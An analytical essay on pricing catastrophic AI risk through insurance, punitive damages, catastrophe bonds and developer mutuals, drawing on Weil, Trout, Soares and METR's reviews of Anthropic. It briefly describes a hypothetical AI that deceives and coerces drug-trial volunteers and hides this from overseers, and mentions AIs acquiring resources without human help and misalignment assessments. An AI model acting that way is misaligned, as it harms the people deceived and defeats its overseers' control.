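The price of capped cover wouldn't be enough to determine the tail exponent a, which measures how quickly losses become less likely as they get larger. Suppose there is a 1% yearly chance of a loss above $100 million, and the developer buys cover up to $10 billion. The insurer's expected loss is about $2 million a year if a is 2, and $4.7 million if a is 1.1. A premium of $9.5 million would be 4.8 times the expected loss in the first case and twice the expected loss in the second, and both multiples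 are within the usual range for catastrophe bonds. But society's total expected loss would be $2 million a year in the first case and $11 million in the second.

### What a clean record proves

Developers can point out that no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe of this kind. After n years without one, the upper limit on the yearly chance of a catastrophe is about 3/n, the same as the limit on the failure rate after n passed tests. This limit is the yearly chance p at which n years without a catastrophe would have a 5% probability, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

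ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the record is four years long. The 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few years, and the exact 95% upper limit on the chance of such a loss is 53% a year. Even if the true chance were 10% a year, four years without such a loss would happen about two times in three. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 years without one, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

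Nuclear insurers can learn faster than AI insurers because they have more reactors to watch. If all 95 American reactors ran for 30 years without a meltdown, those 2,850 reactor-years would put the upper limit on a reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown at about one in 950. AI has only a handful of leading developers, and their products change much faster than reactors do. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. A year without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the next year's models will be safe.

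For human extinction, the record proves even less. Anybody who is alive to look at it will find it clean.

### When nobody is left to collect

Insurance against human extinction would never pay out, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The premium would therefore be the same whether the chance of extinction was one in a million or one in ten. Trout treats it as obvious that no commercial insurer can cover extinction. He and his colleagues add that insuring smaller disasters linked to it might still help prevent it, since a developer that guards against a bad accident may also be guarding against a worse one. That seems plausible, but the premium would still reflect only the risk of the smaller disasters.

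For disasters that people survive, the danger is that the price will be too high. AI Frontiers' point about AI shares applies to most of what investors own, because AI companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release. Trout and colleagues doubt that any insurer could fully protect itself from a crash in those shares, even if it had sold no AI cover.

Economists model this by assuming that a dollar matters more to people when they are poorer. In a simple version, if a disaster halves investors' wealth, each dollar they lose in it counts double. If they are more cautious, it may count eight times as much. A bond with a 1% yearly chance of losing everything would then need a spread of roughly 2% in the first case and 8% in the second. As the disaster gets worse, investors want more for each dollar of expected loss, until the disaster is so bad that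 money stops mattering and they would take the risk for almost nothing.

A loan can do slightly better. Someone who expects the world to end should be glad to borrow $100 today and promise to repay $200 in ten years, since they would repay only if the world survived. If safe investments earn 4% a year, the deal is fair to both sides when the chance of extinction in that time is about 26%. A lender would mostly worry about whether the borrower would still have the money.

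Ordinary interest rates should reflect the same reasoning, but the effect would be tiny. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 77 years would add about 0.14 percentage points to rates. A 0.38% chance would add 0.005 points, too little to distinguish from normal movements.

### Paying people before the disaster

If nobody could collect after a disaster, a developer could pay beforehand. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned about extinction from AI, suggested this in 2023 in *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*. A developer would pay everyone whose life it put at risk for permission to take that risk. Soares compares this to aircraft operators, who could in principle owe a tiny fee to the people whose houses they fly over, because a plane might crash. A developer that couldn't afford the payments would have to stop.

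A reader of the essay estimated the cost. He put the chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 at 0.38%, a figure from forecasters with strong track records, and valued the world at 20 times its yearly economic output. Spread over 77 years, the payments came to about $100 billion a year, or roughly $12 per person. He acknowledged that this ignored the value of human life.

The other rows of the table use different inputs. An Anthropic researcher's colleague put the chance of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). The $10 million figure is roughly the value American regulators place on one life, as Filan notes in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

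| Chance of extinction | Value of what would be lost | Bill per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 20 years of world output | $100 billion |
| 10% | 20 years of world output | $2.6 trillion |
| 0.38% | $10 million for each person alive | $4 trillion |
| 10% | $10 million for each person alive | Over $100 trillion |

The last bill is about as much as the world produces in a year. Whoever chose the inputs used to calculate it would be deciding whether AI companies could exist, and unlike an insurer, they would lose no money by choosing badly. Soares imagined that large prediction markets might show how high the risk is. But traders who correctly bet on extinction couldn't collect, so prices in those markets would understate the risk. Extinction insurance would be cheap for the same reason.

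One reader said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but that if he already had $50 million, no sum would be enough. If everyone had to agree, a single such person could veto the project. But requiring everyone's agreement would also stop planes from flying over people who never consented. Readers' objection to how developers would pay is harder to answer. Soares would let them pay partly with a share of the wealth their AI might create. A company that planned to keep 10% of that wealth could offer to keep 9% and call the difference its premium, without spending anything or changing its behavior.

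Soares replied that he was not proposing a policy, but arguing that risking other people's lives without being able to pay for the damage is a kind of theft. He instead favors a coordinated halt enforced by governments. The moral argument is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish what the payment should be.

### Charging for near misses

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would instead make developers pay after accidents that people survive. Courts normally make a company pay for the harm it did, but he wants them to add punitive damages for the much greater harm it risked.

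*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a dangerous drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury decides that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Divided among the victims, that would give each of them $20 million on top of the $100,000.

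Weil's general formula appears in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. One victim's punitive damages are

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. EP measures how much the precautions that would have prevented this injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. If a precaution halves the injuries and cuts the catastrophic risk by 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of that measure over all the compensable harm. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion, CP/CT is 1%, and EP equals EA, which gives the $20 million.

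A jury would set N after hearing experts for each side. Weil suggests that tests of the model could estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that it was capable of taking the route and the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 10% and 2%, the combined chance would be 0.2%. He also wants the jury to consider only what a reasonable developer could have known at the time of release. That will be difficult for jurors who have spent weeks hearing from the victims.

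He isn't very worried about inaccurate juries. If their errors average out, a developer that can pay the largest awards will still expect to pay roughly the right amount. Suppose nine juries in ten would award nothing for the catastrophic risk and the tenth would award $20 billion. The average award is the correct $2 billion, but a company with only $10 billion would pay $1 billion on average.

A more serious problem is that the accident may never happen, in which case the developer pays nothing. In the drug example, the developer pays $2 billion only because the trial went wrong. If there had been just a 10% chance of a survivable accident, a $2 billion award would have meant an expected cost of $200 million when the developer decided to release the system. To charge for the whole risk, the jury would have to award $20 billion. If the chance were 1%, it would have to award $200 billion,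 about all the cash Anthropic has. Weil's formula allows for this, because CT is the harm expected in advance. But he then suggests that courts could measure the harm actually done, which would bring the award back to $2 billion.

He accepts that his scheme works badly if developers think such warning accidents are unlikely. In a reply to a reader of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he also concedes that a developer might work hard to prevent small accidents while doing little about the catastrophe. The EP term makes a developer pay more for accidents closely linked to the catastrophe, but a developer that had no accidents would pay nothing, however dangerous its model.

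The economist Robin Hanson has a related proposal that would leave the jury with less of this arithmetic to do. Defendants would face extra liability whenever an AI harmed someone they had a duty to protect and one of eight listed warning signs was present. Somebody would still have to decide how large the extra liability should be.

American law is an obstacle to both ideas. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let the award greatly exceed the victim's own loss. In the drug trial, the award would be 200 times that loss. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. A law would also put developers on notice before the first accident, when the threat is supposed to change what they do.

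His wider plan would make developers pay for certain harms even without proof that they were careless. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that such rules can leave the people they protect worse off, if the extra safety is worth less to them than the extra cost of insurance against injury. That worry is reasonable for everyday accidents but weaker for catastrophes, where victims have no comparable insurance.

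Near-miss damages would give outsiders a public estimate, based on cross-examined evidence, of how likely one company's model was to cause a catastrophe. A private premium doesn't give them that. But a jury would make the estimate, and an insurer might never risk its own money on it. Some American states, including California and New York, don't allow insurers to pay a company's punitive damages, so a developer's premium there would leave out the catastrophic risk even if Weil's rules became law.

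## Proposed catastrophe bonds for AI developers

Weil and Daniel Reti proposed a catastrophe bond for AI developers in a January 2026 AI Frontiers article. Investors in the bond would risk their own money on their estimate of the danger, unlike the jurors in Weil's near-miss scheme.

Reti has a business interest in the idea. He is the co-founder and chief executive of Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk, according to InsureTech Connect's *Daniel Reti*. On F4 Fund's website, Exona says it offers insurers a "Risk Engine" that turns signals from AI systems into underwriting advice. A market in AI bonds would need a lot of this kind of measurement, so Exona could gain from one.

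### The developer as sponsor

The bond would work much like USAA's hurricane bond, with the developer paying a yearly coupon to investors in a special purpose vehicle. Reti and Weil think developers might want this protection because people are already suing them and the courts haven't yet settled what they owe. Regulators could also make minimum bond cover a condition of a developer's license.

The coupon would combine a base rate with a surcharge that moved with a "Catastrophic Risk Index". The index would score each developer's safety practices, and a developer with a worse score would pay more. Reti and Weil compare the index to a credit rating.

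They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year, and apply a risk multiple of 4 to 6 because AI is so unfamiliar. The developer's yearly payment would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the cover

Reti and Weil guess that a large developer, which already spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety and compliance, could afford about $10 million a year for the bonds. Five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) would together pay $50 million a year. That would fund $500 million of cover if the annual cost were 10% of the cover, or $357 million at 14%, which they round to $350 million. They think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years if regulators required the bonds and more companies joined.

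### Checking the numbers

Reti and Weil's formula adds the expected loss to a multiple of itself, but the multiple normally used in the market already includes the expected loss. By the market's measure, a payment of 10% to 14% on a 2% expected loss is a multiple of 5 to 7, which is at or above the top of the 2 to 5 range they take from past bonds. If they had used multiples of 4 to 6 in the usual way, the payment would have been 8% to 12%, and $50 million a year would have bought between $417 million and $625 million of cover.

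A multiple of 5 to 7 isn't unreasonable for a new risk, since investors in Beazley's 2024 cyber bonds got more than 10. But it widens the range of risks an outsider has to consider if, for example, a developer pays 12% and the outsider doesn't know what multiple the investors wanted.

| Multiple | Expected loss per year | Same as losing everything once in |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0% | 17 years |
| 5 | 2.4% | 42 years |
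| 7 | 1.7% | 58 years |
| 10.7, as on Beazley's 2024 bonds | 1.1% | 89 years |

The 2% is Reti and Weil's own assumption, and they say the true probability is highly uncertain. Nobody has modeled it the way AIR modeled USAA's hurricanes.

The proposal also leaves open whether the five developers would share one pool or each have their own bond. If they share a $500 million pool with a 2% yearly chance of losing everything, each developer accounts for about 0.4%, or one catastrophe in 250 years. If each has its own $100 million bond with a 2% chance, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one developer fails in a given year is nearly 10%. An outsider who mixed up the two arrangements would misjudge each developer's risk by a factor of five.

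Trout and colleagues consider a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage, which they think could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown. A $500 million pool would cover only about 0.5% of the direct damage, and a $5 billion pool about 5%. To cover all of it at 10% to 14%, developers would have to pay $10 billion to $14 billion a year, and investors would have to put up about $100 billion, more than the $67.6 billion in the entire catastrophe bond market.

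So victims would depend mainly on the developer's own money. Anthropic, with nearly $200 billion in cash after its share sale, could in principle pay for the $100 billion disaster on its own.

### Deciding when the bond pays

Reti and Weil describe three possible triggers. The bond could pay when a court awards damages against the developer, when a defined, measurable event occurs, or when losses from AI across the whole industry pass a set level.

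Courts are the most careful at deciding who caused the harm, but they are slow. Catastrophe bonds usually last about three years, whereas the last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident. The vehicle would have to hold investors' money until the case finished, and investors would want a higher spread in return. The price would also depend on liability law. If there is a 2% chance of a catastrophe and a one-in-four chance that a court would then hold the developer liable, the expected loss is 0.5%, and an outsider could easily take that to mean the model is much safer than it is.

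A bond triggered by a measured event can pay out much more quickly. Reti and Weil's example is an AI gaining access to resources above some threshold without human help. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* suggests others, such as an outage at the AI provider, a return to an earlier version of the model, or a suspension of the service. All of these could be very poor indicators of a catastrophe. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks because of export controls, which might have triggered a suspension bond although no catastrophe had happened. A model that helped somebody engineer a virus might never go offline.

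A hurricane is easier to write into a contract than a fault in an AI model, because it comes from outside the insurance market and its damage rises with its wind speed. A model fault can come from the provider's own update, and it has no equivalent of wind speed. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* lists six ways to cover a failure that hits many customers of one model at once, in their expected order of appearance. Catastrophe bonds are fifth, just before a government backstop.

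The industry-wide trigger avoids arguments over whose model was responsible. Reti and Weil concede that it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful, since a rival's disaster could set off the payout, but they hope the surcharge would make up for this. The price would mostly reflect the risk of the industry as a whole, so it wouldn't help an outsider compare developers.

Someone would have to decide which losses count as AI losses. Investors in American Family's catastrophe bonds lost their remaining $88 million or so in 2011 when a modeling firm reclassified one storm, and AI losses will be harder to classify than storms. A reader commenting on AI Frontiers' Substack asked what would happen if an AI tricked a person into helping it, if a person helped willingly, or if AIs from several developers worked together. If a criminal gang did most of the work on an attack that caused $2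 billion in losses and a model did a tenth, the industry's total AI losses could rise by $2 billion, $200 million or nothing, depending on the rule.

Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, so that a technical failure would move the money into escrow and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would stop the bond from expiring before the court ruled, but victims would still have to wait for the ruling.

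Proponents expect experiments to show which trigger works best, as happened in the market for hurricane bonds. But a variety of triggers would make it harder for outsiders to compare developers' risk. If one developer's bond pays on a court award and another's pays on an outage, their spreads would differ even if their models were equally dangerous.

### AI risk bonds

A different design, the AI risk bond, lets the developer choose the trigger. Unlike Reti and Weil's bond, which covers disasters on the scale of an attack on the power grid, it covers failures of today's systems, such as an AI that exploits a loophole in its instructions or keeps making confident false statements where accuracy matters.

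The developer would define the bad outcome before selling the bond, and independent auditors would rate both the definition and the developer's safety practices. Investors would use the ratings to help set the yield, with no formula linking the two. If the bad outcome happened, the money would go straight from escrow to the victims. Reti and Weil are less clear about where the money would go, and describe the bonds mainly as protection that developers buy for themselves.

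The design includes a simple model of the yield. An investor has $1 and can put it in a safe asset, which returns r, or in the bond, which returns R if nothing goes wrong and nothing if it does. If p is the chance of the bad outcome and a measures how cautious the investor is, the two choices are equally attractive when

(1 − p)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

Solving for R gives

R = −(1/a) × ln[(e^(−ar) − p)/(1 − p)]

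The formula only works if p is less than e^(−ar). Otherwise, no yield is high enough to persuade the investor to buy the bond. The table uses a safe return of 4%, so r is 1.04.

| Investor's caution (a) | Extra yield wanted for a 2% chance of losing everything | Chance of loss at which the investor refuses any yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% | 35% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 12% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 4.4% |

The model exaggerates the effect of caution because its investor puts everything into one asset, while a real fund would buy a small slice of the bond. But it shows how the same danger can produce very different prices.

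The chance p depends on the average impact that investors expect from the AI system (μ), how uncertain they are about that impact (s), and how bad the outcome must be to trigger the bond (τ).

p = 1/(1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

A developer could lower the yield on its bonds by making its system safer, which raises μ, or by explaining the system better, which reduces s. Both would be good for the public, but an outsider couldn't tell from the lower yield which had happened, and disclosure can reassure investors without making the system any safer.

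The developer could also lower the yield it pays by making the trigger harder to meet. Investors lose money when the trigger is met, so the model implies that they should accept a lower yield for a narrow trigger, although the design's supporters expect them to demand a higher one. Investors would dislike a vague trigger because it invites disputes. But victims care most that the bond pays when they are harmed, which is against investors' interests. The World Bank's pandemic bonds had very clear triggers but never paid for Ebola in Congo.

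The auditors are supposed to correct for this by giving weak triggers poor ratings, but an investor who had read the contract would still willingly buy a poorly rated bond that was very unlikely to pay out.

### A price that repeats a score

In Reti and Weil's design, investors and anyone reading the bond's price would get much of their information from the index. Suppose two developers each sponsor a $100 million bond at a base rate of 10%, plus a surcharge that ranges from zero for the best score to 4% for the worst. The developer with the best score pays $10 million a year and the one with the worst pays $14 million. The formula produces the $4 million gap, so the gap reflects no judgment by investors, and an outsider could learn as much from the two scores alone.

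If each developer had to negotiate its own base rate, that rate would reflect investors' views of the developer. Investors who thought the index understated one company's risk would demand a base rate of, say, 13% from it and 10% from its rivals. To see this, an outsider would need to subtract the surcharge and compare the base rates. If every developer paid the same base rate, investors could show their doubts only by refusing to buy the bond or by selling it later at a discount. For a three-year bond that paid 3 points a year too little, the discount would be about 7 cents on the dollar, but catastrophe bonds trade so seldom that it might not appear for months.

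The surcharge would also be a weak incentive at first. At 4% interest, Anthropic would earn $4 million on its cash in under five hours. Even with $1 billion of cover, a developer with the worst score would pay only $40 million a year more than one with the best.

The index's usefulness depends on how much its compilers can find out. Reti and Weil name METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and reviews developers' safety claims, among the groups whose work could feed into it. METR's recent reviews of Anthropic give a good idea of what the compilers would face.

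Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the danger from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing goals that nobody intended, is low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto the review, though it didn't remove anything.

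METR got much more access for its next assessment, which concerned the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So the developer and a well-informed reviewer could disagree about whether the same models had crossed the threshold.

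An index compiler would have to turn judgments like these into a number. Anthropic's August report calls severe undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and says that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One compiler might take these phrases to mean a 1% chance of such misalignment and an 80% chance of preventing the harm, which gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. Another might read them as 5% and 60%, which gives 2%. Both readings are fair, but at a multiple of 6 they would give spreads of 1.2% and 12%.

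The people who compile the index would also need protection from the companies they score. Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could run it, but a consortium would have an obvious conflict of interest. The AI risk bond design has better safeguards. A neutral body would assign auditors to developers in rotation, auditors couldn't sell consulting to the companies they rated, and a public or industry-funded board would review a random sample of their reports. Similar reforms made auditors more truthful in Gujarat, although auditors there were also paid from a central fund.

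### When nobody buys the bond

Reti and Weil claim that a failed bond sale would be a warning. This holds if investors can tell dangerous models from safe ones, but investors who know nothing about the risk also refuse to buy.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is much more dangerous than its developer claims. Investors who are good judges might refuse the bond 90% of the time when the model is that dangerous and 10% of the time when it isn't. A failed sale should then raise the outsider's estimate to about 69%. If investors are poor judges and refuse the bond 80% of the time even when the model isn't that dangerous, the estimate should rise only to about 22%.

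Investors today are probably closer to poor judges of AI risk than good ones. Nobody has records of AI catastrophes, and the firms that model disasters have only begun to consider them. Evans reports that Brittany Baker of CyberCube, the firm that modeled Chubb's cyber bond, sees AI risk as a future factor in this market. The yield formula for AI risk bonds also supports this view, since it implies that cautious investors would refuse any yield once the chance of loss reached 4.4%, while bolder ones would keep investing until it reached 35%.

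Bonds can also fail to appear for reasons unrelated to danger. Reinsurance was cheap in the first eight months of 2026, so nobody sold a public cyber bond during that time. No developer has sponsored an AI bond yet, but this is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous AI is.

A successful sale could also mislead outsiders about how risky the developer thinks its models are. If the bond cost 12% a year, a developer that cared only about average costs would want it only if it thought the chance of a payout was above 12%. But a developer might also sponsor a bond to satisfy customers or to look responsible. If a regulator required all developers to sponsor bonds, outsiders would not have to guess at the motive.

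Outsiders could learn much more from a failed sale if they could compare it with others. If investors bought one developer's bond and refused another's in the same month, with the same trigger and terms, general ignorance about AI would be a poor explanation for the difference. It would help even more if sellers published the bids they received. If investors who had refused a bond at 14% offered to buy it at 25%, outsiders could at least compare that price with the bids for other developers' bonds.

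### Gaining from a failure

Catastrophe bonds for AI developers would have a source of moral hazard that hardly exists in ordinary catastrophe bonds. An insurer can't cause a hurricane, but a developer decides when to release its model, how many safeguards to add and what to tell the public, and it would receive the investors' money if the model failed.

The bonds that Reti and Weil describe would give a developer little reason to take more risks. A disaster that cut OpenAI's reported value of $852 billion by only 1% would cost its owners about $8.5 billion, or 85 times the payout on a $100 million bond. But this is true only because the payout is so small. If the bond paid $50 billion, enough to help victims substantially, a developer might take more risks.

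Paying victims directly, as AI risk bonds would, reduces the problem, though the developer still benefits if the payments settle claims it would otherwise have to pay. Sponsors can also keep part of the loss, as USAA kept 20%. A cleaner solution is for someone else to sponsor the bond. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers catastrophe bonds for insurers whose customers all use the same model, and rates the moral hazard as low because those insurers don't control the model's provider. Investors would still price the chance that the model fails, but the developer would receive no payout.

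Outsiders could also be tempted to trigger an AI bond if dealers sold them contracts that paid out when it was triggered. A trigger based on a measured event would be the easiest to abuse, because a person might get an agent past a resource threshold without doing much other damage. A $5 million contract would be worth a hundred times OpenAI's $50,000 reward for a biology jailbreak, and its owner would have a strong reason to keep the method secret until it worked.

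Anyone who wants to profit from an AI disaster can already bet against Anthropic's shares, so a few hundred million dollars of bonds would add little to the temptation to cause one. The contract could also exclude deliberate attacks, but then it would not cover terrorism, which is one of the main things people fear from AI.

Banning opposite bets would make the price less informative. For example, three of ten funds might think the chance of a payout is 1% while the other seven think it is 5%. If the three have enough money to buy the whole bond, the price will reflect their view, and the other seven can only stay away. Opposite bets would let the pessimists push the price up. Without those bets, the bond looks safer than most of the funds think it is. The risk load has the opposite effect, making a bond look more dangerous than its buyers think it is, and an outsider can't measure either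 effect.

### When technology shares fall too

Reti and Weil suggest that investors could buy the bonds and bet against technology shares. An AI catastrophe would probably lower the price of those shares, so gains on the bet would offset losses on the bonds.

The hedge can be expensive. Suppose a fund owns $10 million of AI bonds that pay a 12% spread, and expects a catastrophe to halve the price of AI shares. To cover a total loss on the bonds, it would have to bet $20 million against the shares. If there is no catastrophe and the shares rise 20% in a year, the fund loses $4 million on that bet and earns $1.2 million from the spread. It could instead buy options, which limit the loss to their cost, but it would want a higher spread to pay for them. Part of the spread would then cover the hedge, so an outsider who took the whole spread as a measure of danger would overestimate the danger.

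Funds that specialize in catastrophe bonds may not be able to buy bonds that cover AI risks, since their clients chose them to avoid the stock market. Willard (2026), in *Deploying ILS capital into cyber, AI, data centres requires right fund structures*, reports that Luca Albertini, of the fund manager Leadenhall Capital Partners, thinks insurance-linked investors' money can go into AI risks only through suitable kinds of fund. The buyers might therefore be hedge funds, which Reti and Weil also expect to take part. Hedge funds are good at pricing unusual risks but have less experience with this kind of bond.

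### Bonds after an audit

A developer will always know more about its model than investors do, and a bond can't replace an audit. Trout and colleagues raise this as an objection to relying on bonds to discover the risk, but Reti and Weil also expect audits before any sale. Weil co-wrote both papers.

The audit would be a large expense for a small bond. If a proper assessment of a model cost $3 million, it would add 1% a year to the cost of a three-year, $100 million bond, which is half the 2% expected loss. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, partly because investors have to put up all the money in advance. That requirement makes the bonds expensive even where risk models exist.

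If a developer has already been audited, a bond needs to add something to the audit, and it could do so if investors saw evidence that the public can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers, but METR could still publish its overall conclusions. A bond sale might work similarly. A few large funds would study the secret evidence under a confidentiality agreement, and the public would see only the spread they agreed to. Unlike METR, the funds would lose money if they were wrong.

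But METR could also explain its doubts, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outsider wouldn't know from a 12% spread whether the funds had seen something alarming in the evidence or had charged extra because they struggled to make sense of it.

Governments could narrow the gap in knowledge. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from their classified tests of advanced models, for example on how much a model helps with biological weapons, because no private evaluator could run such tests. Bond investors could use those scores too. If governments published them, outsiders could check whether the spread moved when a score changed.

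## Proposals to make AI developers insure

A developer that dislikes the price of a bond or a policy can go without one, and outsiders then learn very little. Several researchers want a law that takes away this choice, as Congress did for nuclear operators.

### Who buys without a law

Judgment-proof and cash-rich developers both gain little from buying cover, so the developers that do buy may be unlike the rest. Suppose four developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster and a fifth has a 5% chance. If only the fifth buys cover, an accurate price would reflect a 5% risk. If only the other four buy, perhaps to impress business customers, it would reflect a 1% risk. The industry average is 1.8%, and an outsider wouldn't know whether the price overstated or understated it.

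Trout asks which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most he thinks insurers could cover for one company. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but startups such as Anthropic probably couldn't. Anthropic could now survive one too, after its share sale, but smaller developers still might not.

He gives more weight to other reasons to make insurance compulsory. Developers are racing for market share, and each one's safety research also helps competitors who paid nothing for it. Young companies tend to neglect rare disasters, and the company most willing to press ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurer could correct for these problems even in a company with plenty of money.

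### A narrow mandate

Trout compares two possible laws. The first would make many companies that build or use AI insure against many kinds of harm, for about $100 million each, with almost any insurer. He expects it to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, undercut one another on price, and wait for claims before working out what to charge.

The law he prefers would apply only to the few frontier developers, and only to specified catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Ordinary policies exclude these. Each developer would need cover of about $2 billion or more from a financially strong insurer that it didn't own. An insurer risking that much on a few clients would have to work out how a catastrophe might happen and press developers to guard against it, rather than wait for claims.

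The premium might be a decent guide to how likely a catastrophe is. Most of the catastrophes in question would cost far more than the $2 billion of cover, so the insurer would usually pay out all of it or nothing. Its expected loss, as a share of the cover, would be close to the chance that a catastrophe happens and a court holds the developer liable.

Insurers told Trout that they might charge roughly 6% to 10% of the limit for coverage of a few hundred million dollars. Insurers usually charge 2 to 5 times the expected loss, so those prices imply a 1.2% to 5% chance of a full payout each year. At 8%, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year, about what Anthropic would earn on its cash in a week at 4% interest. The policy would pay for only 2% of a $100 billion disaster, so the public would gain more from the insurer's scrutiny than from its money.

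Trout doubts that insurers would sell much more than $500 million of this cover on their own. He wants the government to encourage developers to form a mutual. If they don't, it could set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which insurers must share a risk none of them wants. Developers would probably prefer the mutual, which would be cheaper because it returns any surplus to its members.

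### Developers insuring one another

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Rune Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review its members' incidents and pool their safety research. They think courts do this badly, since most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

A fire mutual in 1700s Philadelphia shows why a mutual for AI developers might work. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, describes the city's wooden houses, which stood so close together that one owner's carelessness could burn down the neighbors' homes. Benjamin Franklin founded the mutual in 1752, and it encouraged people to build in brick. A homeowner gets only part of the benefit of a fireproof wall, but an insurer that covers the whole street gets nearly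 all of it. A mutual that covered every leading AI developer would similarly gain whenever one member's safety research made the others' models safer.

The mutual would start out short of money. If five members each bought $2 billion of cover at 8%, it would collect $800 million in its first year. Without reinsurance, a single full claim that year would leave it $1.2 billion short, or $240 million per member. Sharing that risk would give members a good reason to inspect one another.

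AI developers in a mutual might not let one another look very closely, however. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's assessment to avoid helping rival developers, and those rivals would part-own the mutual. Nuclear operators had less reason to keep secrets from one another because many of them sold electricity in different places. But Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that many of the largest American law firms compete fiercely and still run mutuals together.

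Stetler would divide the risk into three layers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure catastrophic losses. The pool could probably price recurring losses well because they would soon build up a record, but its prices would not be much of a guide to the risk of catastrophe. The price of that risk would depend on what the government charged for reinsurance, and it charges insurers nothing in advance for reinsuring terrorism losses.

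Friedman's own proposal would make developers pay for one another's catastrophes. If a developer with $50 billion caused $130 billion of harm, its rivals would owe the remaining $80 billion. A formula would divide that bill according to each rival's riskiness, using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

These measures mostly reflect a developer's size, so one that halved its chance of causing a catastrophe without shrinking would still owe the same share. Developers would also pay nothing in advance, so the risk would be priced only if they bought cover against one another's failures, which Friedman suggests they could do through a mutual insurer. Outsiders would learn a lot from that price, because the developers setting it would understand the technology and could lose billions by misjudging a rival.

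A developer might also take more risks if its rivals would pay part of the cost. Friedman's simplest remedy is to charge the rivals nothing until the company at fault has run out of money. He is wary of applying this strictly, because the bankrupt company might have been close to a major safety breakthrough, and a less careful company might buy its assets. The rivals could also be short of money, since a catastrophe would probably reduce the value of every AI company at once.

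### A survey that pays for honesty

Trout proposed in 2024 that the government insure developers against disasters that no private insurer can cover, and charge a fee for each large training run. A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate its likelihood in a regular survey. If the experts put the chance at 0.1% and the agency put the damage at $1 trillion, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $1 billion.

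Developers know the most about their models, but they want a low fee. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004 for getting honest answers to questions nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the government asks 100 experts whether a certain training run carries more than a 1% chance of disaster. Forty say yes, and each predicts that 35% of the group will say yes. The other 60 say no, and each predicts that 20% will say yes. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share (Prelec uses a geometric average).

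| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 40% | 25% | +0.47 |
| 1% or below | 60% | 74% | −0.20 |

At $10,000 a point, the 40 would each earn about $4,700 and the 60 would each lose about $2,000, though they were the majority. Prelec's method also pays people for accurately predicting the others' answers.

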